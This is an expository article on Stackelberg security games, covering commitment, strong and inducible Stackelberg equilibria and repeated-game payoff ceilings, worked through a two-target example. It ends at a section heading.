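# The Stackelberg equilibrium as a ceiling on defender payoff in security games, and when a strategy that enforces a linear payoff relation can reach it

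## The security game and what it means to commit

A security game is a two-player model in which a defender has too few guards to cover all its targets and an attacker picks one to hit. The defender's plan sets how often each target is guarded, and a new random draw each day decides where the guards stand. The attacker watches long enough to learn those frequencies and then chooses a target. This is a Stackelberg game, in which the defender is the leader, who moves first and in the open, and the attacker is the follower, who reacts.

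The Stackelberg equilibrium is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose 1934 book, *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*, analyzed competing firms. One firm sets its output, a rival observes it and sets its own, and the first firm gains from moving first, provided it cannot change its output afterward. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) trace the idea from there to leaders who commit to a randomized choice, and then to patrol scheduling. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR since August 2007 to decide which inbound roads get a checkpoint. According to Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, the police had previously alternated checkpoints from day to day, a routine an observer could learn. The US Federal Air Marshal Service began using IRIS to assign marshals to flights in 2009, and the US Coast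 Guard began using PROTECT to schedule boat patrols in the Port of Boston in April 2011.

In a game played once, the ceiling on what such a defender can earn is its payoff at the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), the best commitment against an attacker who maximizes its own payoff and breaks ties in the defender's favour. In a repeated game, the defender can instead use a zero-determinant (ZD) strategy, which enforces a chosen linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs whatever the attacker does. The question is when a ZD strategy can reach the Stackelberg ceiling, and which features of the payoffs determine this.

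### Targets, guards and payoffs

The standard definition of a security game goes back to *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009). *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) sets it out in full. The attacker chooses one target from a finite list. Each target has four payoffs, one each for the defender and the attacker if the target is guarded when attacked (the covered payoffs), and one each if it is not (the uncovered payoffs). A guard at any other target does not change the defender's payoff from that attack.

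Korzhyk and colleagues allow the defender several guards, and each guard can cover several targets on a single schedule, as an air marshal does by flying out and back. The airport problem is simpler because each unit covers one place, and the repeated games below are simpler still. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, give the defender one guard for K targets. Moving target defence shifts protection around a computer system so that intruders cannot settle on a weak point.

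One assumption about the payoffs does much of the work. Korzhyk and colleagues put it in words: covering a target "helps the defender and hurts the attacker". In symbols, at every target t,

U_d^c(t) > U_d^u(t) and U_a^u(t) > U_a^c(t),

where d and a stand for defender and attacker, and c and u for covered and uncovered. Both inequalities are strict. A game that satisfies both at every target is a standard security game.

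Some papers assume less. Cheng and colleagues state only the first inequality in 2026, so their theorems also apply to games in which a guard makes no difference to the attacker, or even pleases it. An earlier paper, Cheng, Chen and Hong (2023), in *Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game*, has two targets and a different condition on the attacker. It holds the guard's position fixed and compares the two targets: with the guard at target 1 the attacker does better at target 2, and with the guard at target 2 it does better at target 1. (For the defender, the paper requires that either successful defence beat either failed one.)

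The 2023 condition, that the attacker always prefers the target without the guard, resembles the standard assumption that coverage lowers the attacker's payoff at each target, but neither implies the other. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, the attacker gets 0 covered and 1 uncovered at the first target, and 2 covered and 3 uncovered at the second. Coverage lowers the attacker's payoff at both targets, but when the guard is at the second target, the attacker still prefers to go there, for 2 rather than 1, so the 2023 condition fails. Conversely, suppose the attacker gets 0 covered and −1/2 uncovered at target 1, and −1 covered and 1 uncovered at target 2. The attacker always prefers the target without the guard, as the 2023 condition requires, but a guard at target 1 raises its payoff there, so the standard assumption fails.

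Pita and colleagues explain that the airport game is not zero-sum (one side's gain is not exactly the other's loss) because a captured attacker may still profit from the publicity. To break the second inequality, though, publicity would have to make capture worth more to the attacker than a successful attack on the same target. The ARMOR designers gave the attacker a large negative payoff for capture and a large positive one for success. The standard assumption seems the right default for physical security, and a theorem that requires the attacker's half of it to fail applies to unusual cases.

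### Game A

A game with two targets and one guard is enough to show most of what follows. Each pair in the table gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

| Game A | Guard at the attacked target | Guard at the other target |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on target 1 | (2, −1) | (−4, 1) |
| Attack on target 2 | (1, −1) | (−1, 3) |

The defender loses most from an unguarded attack on target 1, while the attacker gains most from one on target 2. Coverage raises the defender's payoff and lowers the attacker's at both targets, so Game A is a standard security game. It also meets the 2023 condition. The game is not zero-sum, because the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 3 from an unguarded attack on target 2.

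A pure strategy for the defender is a fixed post, target 1 or target 2. A mixed strategy is a probability for each post, and with one guard and two targets a single number describes it. Let c be the probability of guarding target 1, so that 1 − c is the probability of guarding target 2. An attack on target 1 meets the guard with probability c, and the expected payoffs are

- defender: 2c − 4(1 − c) = −4 + 6c
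- attacker: −c + (1 − c) = 1 − 2c

An attack on target 2 meets the guard with probability 1 − c, which gives

- defender: (1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c
- attacker: −(1 − c) + 3c = −1 + 4c

A cautious defender might ignore the attacker's payoffs altogether and ask what it can be sure of. The answer is the maxmin value, the highest payoff the defender can guarantee whatever the attacker does. For a given c the defender is sure only of the smaller of −4 + 6c and 1 − 2c. The first rises with c and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is at its largest where they cross:

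−4 + 6c = 1 − 2c, hence 8c = 5 and c = 5/8.

At c = 5/8, both expressions equal −1/4, so the defender gets −1/4 from an attack on either target or any mixture of the two. This is the maxmin value, because the defender would get less than −1/4 from an attack on target 1 if c were lower, and from an attack on target 2 if c were higher.

If the defender always guards target 1, the attacker attacks target 2 for a payoff of 3, and the defender gets −1. If the defender always guards target 2, the defender gets −4. Randomizing therefore raises the defender's guaranteed payoff by 3/4 over the better of these two fixed strategies.

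### Commitment and best response

In the maxmin calculation, the attacker minimizes the defender's payoff regardless of its own. In a Stackelberg game, the attacker instead observes the defender's commitment, a strategy fixed in advance, and plays a best response, which is a strategy that maximizes the attacker's own payoff against that commitment. The attacker never needs to randomize in the one-round game, because the payoff from a mixed attack is a weighted average of the payoffs from the pure ones, so at least one pure attack does as well. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) makes this point for a version of the game with drones.

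The table follows four commitments in Game A through to the attacker's reply.

| c, probability of guarding target 1 | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 | Best response | Defender earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−4, 1) | (1, −1) | target 1 | −4 |
| 1/2 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | target 2 | 0 |
| 5/8 | (−1/4, −1/4) | (−1/4, 3/2) | target 2 | −1/4 |
| 1 | (2, −1) | (−1, 3) | target 2 | −1 |

At c = 1/2 the defender earns 0, which beats the maxmin value. It gives up some security to do so, since it would now lose 1 if the attacker chose target 1. But the attacker gets 0 from attacking target 1 and 1 from attacking target 2, so it has no reason to choose target 1 just to hurt the defender. Both players are better off with an attack on target 2. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, and Korzhyk and colleagues recall that the maxmin and Stackelberg solutions coincide in finite zero-sum games.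 Security games in the field are generally not zero-sum, although the first version of PROTECT used a zero-sum model to avoid estimating two separate sets of payoffs (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012, *PROTECT*).

The same row shows why commitment restricts the defender. Once the defender knows that the attack will fall on target 2, it would like to keep the guard there permanently, since 1 − 2c is largest at c = 0. But if it did so and the attacker saw it, the attack would shift to target 1 and the defender would earn −4. The defender gets 0 only by continuing to guard target 1 some of the time, even though nobody attacks it. Stackelberg's leading firm similarly profits from being unable to cut its output after its rival has reacted, even though it would then like to.

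Commitment can even make an otherwise bad action worth playing. An and Tambe, in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, give an example in which the leader chooses a or b and the follower chooses c or d. The payoffs, leader first, are (3, 1) for a and c, (5, 0) for a and d, (2, 0) for b and c, and (4, 2) for b and d. Action a is better for the leader than b against either reply. If both players move at once, the leader plays a, the follower plays c, and the leader gets 3. If the leader openly commits to b, the follower plays d and the leader gets 4. If the leader instead commits to playing a and b with equal probability, the follower still plays d and the leader gets 4.5 on average.

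All of this depends on the attacker knowing the probabilities but not today's draw. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives the general argument that if the attacker saw the draw before acting, the defender's expected payoff would be an average of what its pure strategies earn, so it could not exceed the payoff of the best one. In Game A, the attacker would attack the unguarded target. The defender would earn −1 with probability c and −4 otherwise, for an expected payoff of −4 + 3c, and could do no better than −1, by always guarding target 1. The cautious plan, c = 5/8, guarantees −1/4 against an attacker who knows only the probabilities, but it would earn −17/8 if the attacker saw the draw.

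Sticking to the odds is the hard part in practice. ARMOR lets officers force or forbid a checkpoint when they have specific intelligence, but Pita and colleagues warn that using this option often can completely change the mixture and make it no longer optimal. The program raises an alert when an officer forces a very unlikely combination or forbids a very likely one, but leaves the decision to the officer.

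To find its best commitment, the defender must know the attacker's payoffs, at least roughly. The attacker needs to know only the odds to best-respond, not the defender's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why the deployed systems use the Stackelberg model. They concede that the model's weak point is that some attackers will strike without surveillance, particularly where security measures are hard to observe, as with undercover officers. The maxmin plan doesn't require the defender to know the attacker's payoffs or the attacker to observe the defender's strategy, but it guarantees the defender only −1/4 in Game A.

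### Many rounds

An airport game has only one round, even though the patrols go out daily. An and Tambe explain that the defender may use the same mixture for months, but a single attack ends the game. Poachers, by contrast, come back, and rangers revise their patrols as reports come in. The repeated games of Cheng and colleagues differ from both because the rounds never end and the defender commits to one rule for all of them before the first. That rule can depend on what happened in earlier rounds, so the defender's behaviour can change while its commitment stays the same.

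A player in such a game cares about its long-run average payoff, which is the total payoff from the first T rounds divided by T, as T grows without bound. (*Equalizer zero-determinant strategy in discounted repeated Stackelberg asymmetric game* (Cheng, Chen and Hong, 2023) instead uses discounted payoffs, which give earlier rounds more weight.) Cheng and colleagues study memory-one strategies, whose action probabilities depend only on both players' actions in the previous round. With two targets, the previous round has four possible outcomes, so a memory-one strategy for the defender consists of four probabilities of guarding target 1, one for each outcome. With K targets, there are K² outcomes, and the strategy has a probability distribution over the K targets for each. When both players use memory-one strategies, the outcomes form a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state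 depends only on the present one. In their other 2023 paper, Cheng and colleagues assume that this chain is regular, meaning that after some fixed number of rounds any outcome can follow any other, so the first round has no effect on the long-run averages.

Reacting to past attacks can hurt the defender, even when the rule sounds natural. Suppose the guard in Game A always goes to the target of the last attack. An attacker who keeps hitting the same target earns −1 a round. One who alternates between the targets always hits the unguarded one, earning 1 and 3 in turn for an average of 2. The defender then averages (−4 − 1)/2 = −5/2, less than the −1 it would get by always guarding target 1. The attacker's best response here is a plan over rounds, so a list of one-round best responses would not include it.

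The maxmin value stays the same. A defender who ignores the past and guards target 1 with probability 5/8 in every round still guarantees an average payoff of −1/4. No rule with memory can guarantee more, because an attacker can hit target 1 with probability 1/4 in every round, and target 2 otherwise. Against this attacker, the defender expects 2/4 − 3/4 = −1/4 a round from guarding target 1 and −4/4 + 3/4 = −1/4 from guarding target 2.

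## The highest payoff a commitment can earn in one round

In Game A, committing to guard target 1 half the time earned the defender 0, compared with a maxmin value of −1/4. To find the most that any commitment can earn, the defender has to compare its payoffs from every mixture it could commit to, given the attack each would provoke.

### The definition and the bound

Write x for a commitment, and U_d(x, t) and U_a(x, t) for the defender's and the attacker's expected payoffs when the attacker hits target t. The attack set Γ(x) contains every target that gives the attacker its highest payoff against x. An SSE is a commitment x* together with a response rule g, which assigns to each possible commitment the target that the attacker will hit. Korzhyk and colleagues require three things of the pair:

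1. No other commitment earns the defender more: U_d(x*, g(x*)) ≥ U_d(x, g(x)) for every x.
2. The attacker always best-responds: g(x) is in Γ(x) for every x.
3. The attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour: U_d(x, g(x)) ≥ U_d(x, t) for every x and every t in Γ(x).

The payoff U_d(x*, g(x*)) is the single-round Stackelberg value. To see that no commitment can beat it, let the defender commit to any x and the attacker reply with any best response t. Then

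U_d(x, t) ≤ U_d(x, g(x)) ≤ U_d(x*, g(x*)).

The first inequality is condition 3, and the second is condition 1. If the attacker mixes among several best responses, the defender's payoff is a weighted average of payoffs that each satisfy the bound, so the average satisfies it too.

The bound holds only if the attacker best-responds. In Game A, a defender who always guards target 1 would earn 2 if the attacker attacked it anyway. The bound also applies only to a single round, since a commitment over many rounds can depend on past play.

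### One linear program per target

There are infinitely many mixtures, but the defender can group them by the target they lead the attacker to choose. For each target t, the standard method, published by Conitzer and Sandholm in 2006, finds the defender's best commitment among those that make t a best response for the attacker. It then picks the best of these commitments.

Suppose the defender has m identical guards, each able to cover any one target, and let c_t be the probability that target t has a guard. The problem for target t is to maximize

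c_t U_d^c(t) + (1 − c_t) U_d^u(t)

subject to

c_t U_a^c(t) + (1 − c_t) U_a^u(t) ≥ c_s U_a^c(s) + (1 − c_s) U_a^u(s) for every other target s,

with every coverage probability between 0 and 1 and their sum at most m. The objective and the constraints are all linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. If no coverage satisfies the constraints, the attacker will never choose t and the defender can drop it. Every commitment makes at least one target a best response, so every commitment appears in at least one of the programs, and the largest result is the single-round Stackelberg value.

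Game A needs two programs, one for each target. Let c again be the probability of guarding target 1. The attacker is willing to hit target 1 when 1 − 2c ≥ −1 + 4c, which means c ≤ 1/3. The defender's payoff from that attack, −4 + 6c, is highest at c = 1/3, where it equals −2. The attacker is willing to hit target 2 when c ≥ 1/3. The defender's payoff from that attack, 1 − 2c, is also highest at c = 1/3, where it equals 1/3. The second payoff is higher, so the SSE commitment is c = 1/3 and the attacker hits target 2. The single-round Stackelberg value of Game A is therefore 1/3, which is 7/12 above the maxmin value.

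The defender solves only one program per target, but each program can be very large in the general form, which has one unknown for every way of placing all the guards. Kiekintveld and colleagues count roughly 800 placements for the dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and 1.7 × 10¹³ for 10 guards and 100 targets. They avoid listing the placements by using coverage probabilities, as in the program above. The payoffs depend only on whether the attacked target is guarded, so 100 probabilities replace the 1.7 × 10¹³ unknowns.

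The defender still has to turn the coverage probabilities back into a mixture of actual assignments. Gan and An (2013), in *Minimum Support Size of the Defender's Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies*, show that with n targets the defender never needs more than n + 1 assignments. With three targets, the defender can cover each target half the time with only two assignments, protecting target 1 alone on half the days and targets 2 and 3 together on the other half.

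Finding the best commitment is much harder when the defender is unsure which type of attacker it faces. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard when there are several possible types with different payoffs. No known algorithm, therefore, solves every large instance quickly.

### A faster method for security games

Standard security games with interchangeable guards don't need linear programming at all. ORIGAMI, an algorithm from the same paper by Kiekintveld and colleagues, works by pushing down the attacker's best available payoff, here called v, as far as the guards allow. To hold the attacker to v at target t, the defender needs coverage

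c_t = (U_a^u(t) − v) / (U_a^u(t) − U_a^c(t)),

and it needs no guard at a target whose uncovered payoff is already v or less.

The procedure starts with v equal to the highest uncovered payoff of any target, where no target requires coverage. As v falls, the required coverage rises, and each further target joins the attack set when v reaches its uncovered payoff. The procedure stops when the coverages add up to m, or when some target in the set is guarded all the time, since the attacker can always get that target's covered payoff. The attacker is then indifferent among the targets in the set, and the defender's value is its highest payoff from an attack on any one of them.

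Lowering v never worsens the defender's best outcome in the attack set. It removes no target from the set, and it increases coverage at every target already there, which raises the defender's payoff if that target is attacked. The amount of computation grows at most with the square of the number of targets.

In Game A, v starts at 3, the attacker's uncovered payoff at target 2. When v reaches 1, target 2 needs coverage (3 − 1)/4 = 1/2, and target 1 joins the set. From there the defender has to cover both, and the single guard runs out when

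(1 − v)/2 + (3 − v)/4 = 1, hence 5 − 3v = 4 and v = 1/3.

The coverages are then 1/3 and 2/3, the same commitment that the linear programs found.

### Commitment and Nash equilibrium

If the attacker can't observe the defender's mixture, the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Game A has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because the attacker would leave any target that the defender always guarded, and the defender would then follow. Both players must therefore mix, and each will mix only when its two options have the same expected payoff. The defender's options are equal when the attacker hits target 1 with probability 1/4. This is the same mixture that held the defender to −1/4 a round in the repeated game, so the defender's equilibrium payoff is also −1/4. The attacker's options are equal only when c = 1/3.

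The defender guards the targets with the same probabilities in both cases, so the difference of 7/12 comes entirely from the attacker's behaviour. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker can't attack target 2 every time, because the defender would respond by always guarding it. A defender who has committed can't respond this way, so the attacker can attack target 2 every time.

In any game, the SSE commitment earns the defender at least as much as any Nash equilibrium. The defender could commit to its Nash strategy. The attacker's Nash strategy is a best response to it, and the tie-breaking rule selects the best response that gives the defender the highest payoff, so the defender gets at least its Nash payoff. The SSE commitment is the defender's best commitment, so it earns at least as much. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove a stronger result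 that also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player.

The defender's highest Nash equilibrium payoff can equal its Stackelberg payoff. Korzhyk and colleagues give a game in which the defender earns 1 for catching an attack on the first target, 2 for catching one on the second, and 0 otherwise. The attacker earns 1 at the first target if it is guarded and 2 if it is not. At the second target, the attacker earns 0 if it is guarded and 1 if it is not. In every Nash equilibrium the defender always guards the first target, which leaves the attacker indifferent between the two. The defender's payoff ranges from 2/3 to 1 depending on how the attacker mixes, and the single-round Stackelberg value is also 1.

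Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in many security games, every SSE strategy is also a Nash strategy, so a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching doesn't have to choose between the two. Their condition is that if a guard may cover a group of targets together, called a schedule, the guard may also cover any part of that group.

The proof uses minimax strategies, which minimize the attacker's best-response payoff. Its first half shows that these are exactly the defender's Nash strategies. Korzhyk and colleagues replace the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum. They then multiply each target's attack probability by the ratio of the defender's gain from coverage there to the attacker's loss, and rescale the results to sum to 1. In Game A, attack probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 become 2/3 and 1/3. The defender ranks its strategies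 in the same order in both games, so its equilibrium strategies are the same in both. In a finite zero-sum game, these are the minimax strategies.

The second half shows that every SSE strategy is minimax. If an SSE strategy were not minimax, the defender could earn more by increasing coverage at every target in the attack set while keeping the attacker indifferent among them. Constructing the new strategy may require reducing coverage at individual targets, so the guards must be free to skip parts of a schedule.

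Under this condition, the defender can use its SSE strategy whether or not the attacker observes it. If both players move at once, it does not matter which equilibrium the attacker plays, because any Nash strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any Nash strategy of the other. The defender's payoff can still depend on observation, as it does in Game A. The Los Angeles checkpoints satisfy the condition, but air marshals do not because they must fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking on that leg, and the attacker would have to believe that commitment.

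Without the condition, the two strategies can differ greatly. In another example from the paper, one guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Targets 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, covered / uncovered | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 | 1 / 0 |
| Attacker, covered / uncovered | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |

Let p be the probability of covering the first pair. The attacker gets 5 − 3p at target 1 and 4 − p at target 2, and never prefers the other two. The defender much prefers an attack on target 1, which the attacker is willing to choose as long as p ≤ 1/2. The SSE commitment is p = 1/2, and the defender earns 9.5. The defender sends the guard to the other two targets half the time, even though the attacker never chooses them, because more protection for the first pair would drive the attacker to target 2. If both players move at once, the defender has no reason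 to do this and covers the first pair all the time. The attacker then hits target 2, and the defender gets −2.

Korzhyk and colleagues found that such cases were very rare in experiments with games that violated the condition. These cases were much more common when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

### Ties

In Game A, the SSE commitment c = 1/3 gives the attacker a payoff of 1/3 at either target, so the attacker has no obvious reason to prefer target 2. The defender earns 1/3 if the attacker chooses target 2 but −2 if it chooses target 1.

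The defender can remove the tie by guarding target 1 slightly more often. At c = 1/3 + ε, for a small positive ε, the attacker gets 1/3 − 2ε from target 1 and 1/3 + 4ε from target 2, so it strictly prefers target 2. The defender earns 1/3 − 2ε.

| c | Attacker at target 1 | Attacker at target 2 | Best response | Defender earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.32 | target 1 | −2.02 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | either | −2 or 1/3 |
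| 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.36 | target 2 | 0.32 |

The defender loses about a hundredth of a point by guarding target 1 a little too often, but more than two points by guarding it a little too rarely. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's exact payoffs should therefore choose c somewhat above 1/3.

The table also shows why researchers assume favourable ties. If the attacker always broke ties against the defender, Game A would have no best commitment. Every c above 1/3 would earn 1 − 2c, so the defender would gain by moving closer to 1/3, but at 1/3 its payoff would drop to −2. An equilibrium with unfavourable ties, known as a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, may therefore not exist, whereas an SSE always does.

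For years, researchers defended the assumption by pointing to the small adjustment. Kiekintveld and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the leader can "often" bring about the favourable outcome this way, and Gan and An wrote in 2013 that the leader "always" can. But Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that scheduling constraints can make the adjustment impossible. They also note that ties are common, because algorithms that avoid giving any target too much or too little protection usually produce one; ORIGAMI does so by design.

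*Inducible Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) includes an example with four targets and one guard. The defender gets 0 if the guard is at the attacked target.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, covered / uncovered | −4 / 2 | −2 / 1 | −4 / 2 | −4 / 2 |
| Defender, uncovered | −1 | −1/2 | −2 | −2 |

If the guard could cover any single target, the SSE coverage would be 4/15, 1/5, 4/15 and 4/15. The attacker would be indifferent among all four targets, and the defender could steer the attack to target 2 by moving a little of that target's coverage to the others. But the guard has to follow one of four schedules: targets 1 and 2 together, target 3 alone, target 4 alone, or targets 2, 3 and 4 together. The SSE commitment uses the first three with probability 1/3 each, so every target has coverage 1/3. The attacker gets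 0 everywhere, and the defender would lose only 1/3 from an attack on target 2.

No other commitment makes target 2 a best response. To derive this, let x₁ to x₄ be the probabilities of the four schedules.

- The attacker gets 2 − 6x₁ at target 1 and 1 − 3(x₁ + x₄) at target 2. For target 2 to be at least as good, x₁ must be at least 1/3 + x₄.
- Target 2 is then worth at most −6x₄ to the attacker. Target 3 is worth 2 − 6(x₂ + x₄), so it is no better than target 2 only if x₂ ≥ 1/3. In the same way, x₃ ≥ 1/3.
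- The four probabilities therefore add up to at least 1 + 2x₄. They must add up to 1, so x₄ = 0 and the other three are exactly 1/3.

Any change to the SSE commitment, however small, sends the attacker to another target. The best nearby commitment uses the first schedule slightly less often. Every patrol that covers target 1 also covers target 2, so both become more attractive, but target 1 gains more and the attacker goes there. The defender gets about −2/3, twice the loss at the SSE.

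### What the defender can secure instead

Guo and colleagues define the utility guarantee of a commitment as the most the defender can secure by playing it, or a commitment arbitrarily close to it, when the attacker breaks all ties against the defender. The commitment with the highest utility guarantee is the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium (ISE). Its value is the least upper bound, over all commitments x, of the defender's worst payoff in the attack set Γ(x). An ISE always exists, and the defender can get as close to its value as it likes without needing the attacker to break ties in its favour.

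In the four-target example, the defender's ISE strategy is to use the first and last schedules half the time each. Target 2 then always has a guard, and targets 1, 3 and 4 tie at −1 for the attacker. If the defender moves a little probability from the first schedule to the last, the attacker strictly prefers target 1, and the defender gets almost −1/2. This is less than the SSE's predicted payoff of −1/3 but more than the −2/3 that the defender could secure with the SSE commitment.

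To compute an ISE, the defender first finds the inducible targets, those that some commitment can make the attacker's only best response. For each target, a linear program finds the largest margin u by which the attacker can be made to prefer it to every other target. The target is inducible if u is positive. Two targets with the same attacker payoffs and the same schedules count as one, and the defender assumes the attacker will choose the one that is worse for the defender. The defender then solves for the SSE using only the inducible targets. In Guo and colleagues' tests with up to 400 targets, this took almost the same time as computing an ordinary SSE.

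The gap between the SSE payoff and what the defender can guarantee can be much larger. In another of their examples, one guard covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 together, with probability p, or target 4 alone. The attacker gets 1 − 2p, 2 − 4p and 3 − 6p at the first three targets and −8 + 12p at the fourth. The defender gets 0 from an attack on target 2 if it is uncovered and 100 if it is covered. At the SSE commitment, p = 1/2, the first three targets tie at 0 for the attacker, and the defender's SSE payoff is 50, from an attack on target 2. But the attacker prefers target 3 to target 2 when p is below 1/2, and target 1 to target 2 when p is above it, so the defender can guarantee only 0 near p = 1/2. The ISE commitment, p = 9/14, leads the attacker to choose target 4 and earns the defender about 8.8.

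Guo and colleagues also generated random games with 400 to 800 targets and 3 or 5 guards. Across ten settings, the SSE payoff was higher than its commitment could secure in 18 to 38 percent of the games, and another commitment could secure more in 4 to 14 percent. These rates probably depend a good deal on how the payoffs were chosen. All were whole numbers between −5 and 5, and the problem depends on exact coincidences among the attacker's payoffs. If a target is sometimes a best response but never the only one, its margin u is exactly 0. Adding any small amount to both the covered and uncovered payoffs of the attacker at that target raises u by the same amount and makes the target inducible. If the same amount is subtracted instead, the attacker never goes there.

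This agrees with a general result in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004). A leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, depending on how the follower breaks ties. In generic games, which are games without such coincidences, the interval shrinks to a single number. But the defender only estimates the attacker's payoffs. When u is positive but tiny, a slight error in the estimates can shift the attack to another target, so relying on such a target is nearly as risky as relying on a tie.

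The difficulty mostly disappears when guards may skip parts of a schedule, which is also the condition under which SSE strategies are Nash strategies. Guo and colleagues prove that every SSE is then an ISE if the attacked target has some coverage. The defender can slightly reduce coverage of that target and leave the rest unchanged, so that the attacker strictly prefers it. Games with one guard who covers one target at a time always meet the schedule condition, and in Game A target 2 has coverage 2/3.

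The proviso about coverage matters even with a single guard. Suppose there are three targets. At each of the first two, the attacker gets 1 if the target is covered and 3 if it is uncovered, while the defender gets 0 and −1 respectively. At the third, the attacker gets 0 if it is covered and 2 if it is uncovered, while the defender gets 1 and 0. The SSE commitment splits the guard evenly between the first two targets. The attacker then gets 2 at every target, and the defender hopes for an attack on the third, where it would get 0. The defender cannot break the tie by reducing coverage at the third target, because there is none to reduce. Any other use of the guard leaves one of the first two targets with coverage below 1/2, and the attacker gets more than 2 there. The most the defender can guarantee itself is therefore −1/2.

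## How the ceiling changes when the game is repeated

In a repeated game, the most a defender can earn depends on how many past rounds it can remember. In Game A, a defender with unlimited memory can earn an average of 1 against a best-responding attacker. A defender that remembers only the previous round can earn at most 1/3, the single-round Stackelberg value. A strategy that averages 1/3 is therefore optimal for a defender with one-round memory but far from optimal for one with unlimited memory.

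### Four values in order

The highest average a defender can earn from a given class of commitments is the repeated-game Stackelberg value for that class. As in the single round, the attacker best-responds and breaks ties in the defender's favour. For any game,

maxmin value ≤ single-round Stackelberg value ≤ value over memory-one strategies ≤ value over all history-dependent strategies.

The first inequality holds because a defender that commits to its maxmin mixture earns at least the maxmin value whatever the attacker does, including when the attacker best-responds. The single-round Stackelberg value is the most that any mixture earns against a best response, so it is at least the maxmin value.

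In the repeated game, the defender can play its strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) mixture independently in every round. This is a memory-one strategy that uses the same probabilities after every outcome. Because the attacker's choices don't affect how the defender plays later, the attacker's average payoff can't exceed its best one-round payoff against that mixture. Attacking the SSE target every round achieves that payoff, so it is a best response, and it gives the defender the single-round SSE value.

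The third inequality holds because every memory-one strategy is also a history-dependent one. Cheng and colleagues restrict the attacker to memory-one strategies as well, but this doesn't lower the attacker's best payoff. Against a fixed memory-one strategy, the attacker faces a Markov decision process, a one-player problem in which the state is the last outcome, and some rule that picks one target for each state is optimal. More generally, *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) credits Chen and colleagues with the result that, in an infinitely repeated game, a best response to a strategy with k rounds of memory needs only k rounds of memory itself. *K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues, shows that it may need more in a finitely repeated game.

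The second inequality can be strict. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2022) uses the prisoner's dilemma to show that repeating the single-round commitment may not be optimal. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. In a single round, the follower defects against any commitment, so the leader does best to defect too and gets 1. If the game repeats forever, the leader can commit to tit for tat, which copies the follower's last move. The follower then does best to cooperate every time, and the leader averages 3.

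### The ceiling with unlimited memory

To find the top of the chain in Game A, start with what the attacker can secure for itself. If it hits target 1 with probability 2/3 in every round, its expected payoff is

- −2/3 + 3/3 = 1/3 when the guard is at target 1
- 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 when the guard is at target 2.

No commitment can therefore hold the attacker below 1/3, and a best response always gives it at least that much.

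The defender's limit follows from the four possible pairs of payoffs. Write u_d and u_a for the two long-run averages. The sum 4u_d + 3u_a equals 5 at (2, −1) and (−1, 3), 1 at (1, −1), and −13 at (−4, 1). Long-run averages are weighted averages of these pairs, so

4u_d + 3u_a ≤ 5.

Since u_a is at least 1/3, u_d is at most 1.

The defender can reach this limit by guarding target 1 in every round, as long as the attacker repeats the cycle target 1, target 1, target 2. The defender then averages (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1 and the attacker (−1 − 1 + 3)/3 = 1/3. If the attacker departs from the cycle, the defender switches permanently to its single-round SSE mixture, which holds the attacker to 1/3. The attacker gains at most 4 in one round by departing, which doesn't change its long-run average, so following the cycle is a best response.

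The attacker is indifferent between the cycle and the punishment, but a small concession makes it prefer the cycle. If the defender lets the attacker hit target 2 in 34 rounds out of 100 instead of one in three, the attacker averages 0.36 and the defender 0.98.

The attacker gets 1/3 both in the cycle and at the single-round SSE. In both cases it attacks target 2 unguarded in a third of the rounds and is caught in the rest. The captures happen at target 2 at the SSE, where each is worth 1 to the defender, and at target 1 in the cycle, where each is worth 2. Gaining 1 more in two thirds of the rounds accounts for the whole difference of 2/3 in the defender's payoff.

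The same argument works in any finite two-player game. Let w be the highest average the attacker can guarantee itself. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, the defender has a mixture that holds the attacker to w, and it can use this mixture as a punishment. The unlimited-memory ceiling is therefore

the largest u_d among feasible average pairs (u_d, u_a) with u_a ≥ w.

This is a linear program in the frequencies of the outcomes. In a zero-sum game, if the attacker gets at least w, the defender gets at most −w. Since −w is the defender's maxmin value, all four values in the chain are equal.

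### One round of memory in Game A

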